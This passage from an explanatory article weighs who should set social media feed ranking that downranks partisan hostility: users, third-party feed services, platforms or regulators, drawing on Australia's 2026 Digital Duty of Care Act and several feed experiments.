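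In Gauthier and colleagues' study, only 24% of participants had been using X's chronological feed beforehand, although X let them switch. The samples differ, so the gap between 24% and 46% doesn't measure inertia exactly, but it fits the claim that many people never act on their preference. YouGov's question was also about chronological order, and someone who wants to keep a personalised feed might still want fewer attacks in it.

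Australia plans to make users choose whether their default feed includes personalised recommendations. Its parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026. Under the plan in the Prime Minister of Australia's *My Feed, My Way* (2026), platforms must notify new and existing users and ask for their choice. The requirement takes effect after 12 months, according to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026).

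The Australian government decided against turning recommendations off by default, Rintoul reports in *Social media laws*. Most experts would have preferred that stronger default, according to Pearlman's *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (2026). The campaign group behind the idea is now asking Britain to adopt it, as Channel 4 News describes in *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026). Requiring users to answer a question overcomes inertia, but the Australian question gives them no choice about hostile posts in particular.

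#### Third-party services

Outside services could offer rankings that users trust more than the platform's own. A conservative group and a liberal group might each publish a feed that downranks contempt, and their supporters would have less reason to suspect political bias. But other services could offer feeds that promote attacks on the other side, and heavy partisans might prefer those.

Few people are likely to install a browser extension to rerank their feeds. Only about 7% of the people who started the screening survey for the experiment by Stray and colleagues went on to install the extension. Many of the others may not have qualified, so this figure is suggestive but doesn't measure demand. Third-party ranking is more practical on platforms that support outside feeds directly, as Bluesky does, but people who never choose such a feed benefit only if enough others do to change what people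 write.

#### The platform

Downranking set by the platform as a default is the most effective arrangement, because it reaches every user, including people who would never opt in, and because only the platform can change the rewards for politicians and other prominent posters. It is also the arrangement that most needs outside checks, because the platform can drop the policy whenever its owner or commercial interests change, as Meta's reversal on political content shows.

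#### The regulator

A regulator could keep a rule in force after a company lost interest in it, and could reach people who don't opt in by making downranking the default. But a government that decides which criticism of its own party counts as hostile has an obvious conflict of interest. Australia's opposition leader called even that country's law, which is mainly about online harms, "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it, according to McGuirk (2026), in *Australia passes online safety law*. In the United States, a survey by the polling firm Change Research (2026) found that most people opposed government oversight of social media, shortly before Meta ended its fact-checking programme there.

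Regulators are better placed to oversee the ranking process than to decide how posts are scored. They can require platforms to publish their ranking rules, let users easily turn off the downranking, and let independent researchers test the classifier on posts about each party. By default, platforms could then slightly downrank only posts that express contempt for ordinary voters or support violence or overturning elections, and users could choose a stronger filter or none. This would reduce exposure to partisan animosity less than the experiment on X did, but it would be much easier to justify to the people whose posts it affects.

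Someone would still have to write the definitions. Stanford HAI's commentary suggests combining democratic participation with a bill of rights, so that a majority can shape the rules but not silence a minority. In practice, a platform could ask a randomly chosen panel of voters from every party to label disputed posts and publish their disagreements. If Democrats and Republicans on the panel could not agree that a type of post was hostile, the platform would have a good reason not to downrank it.
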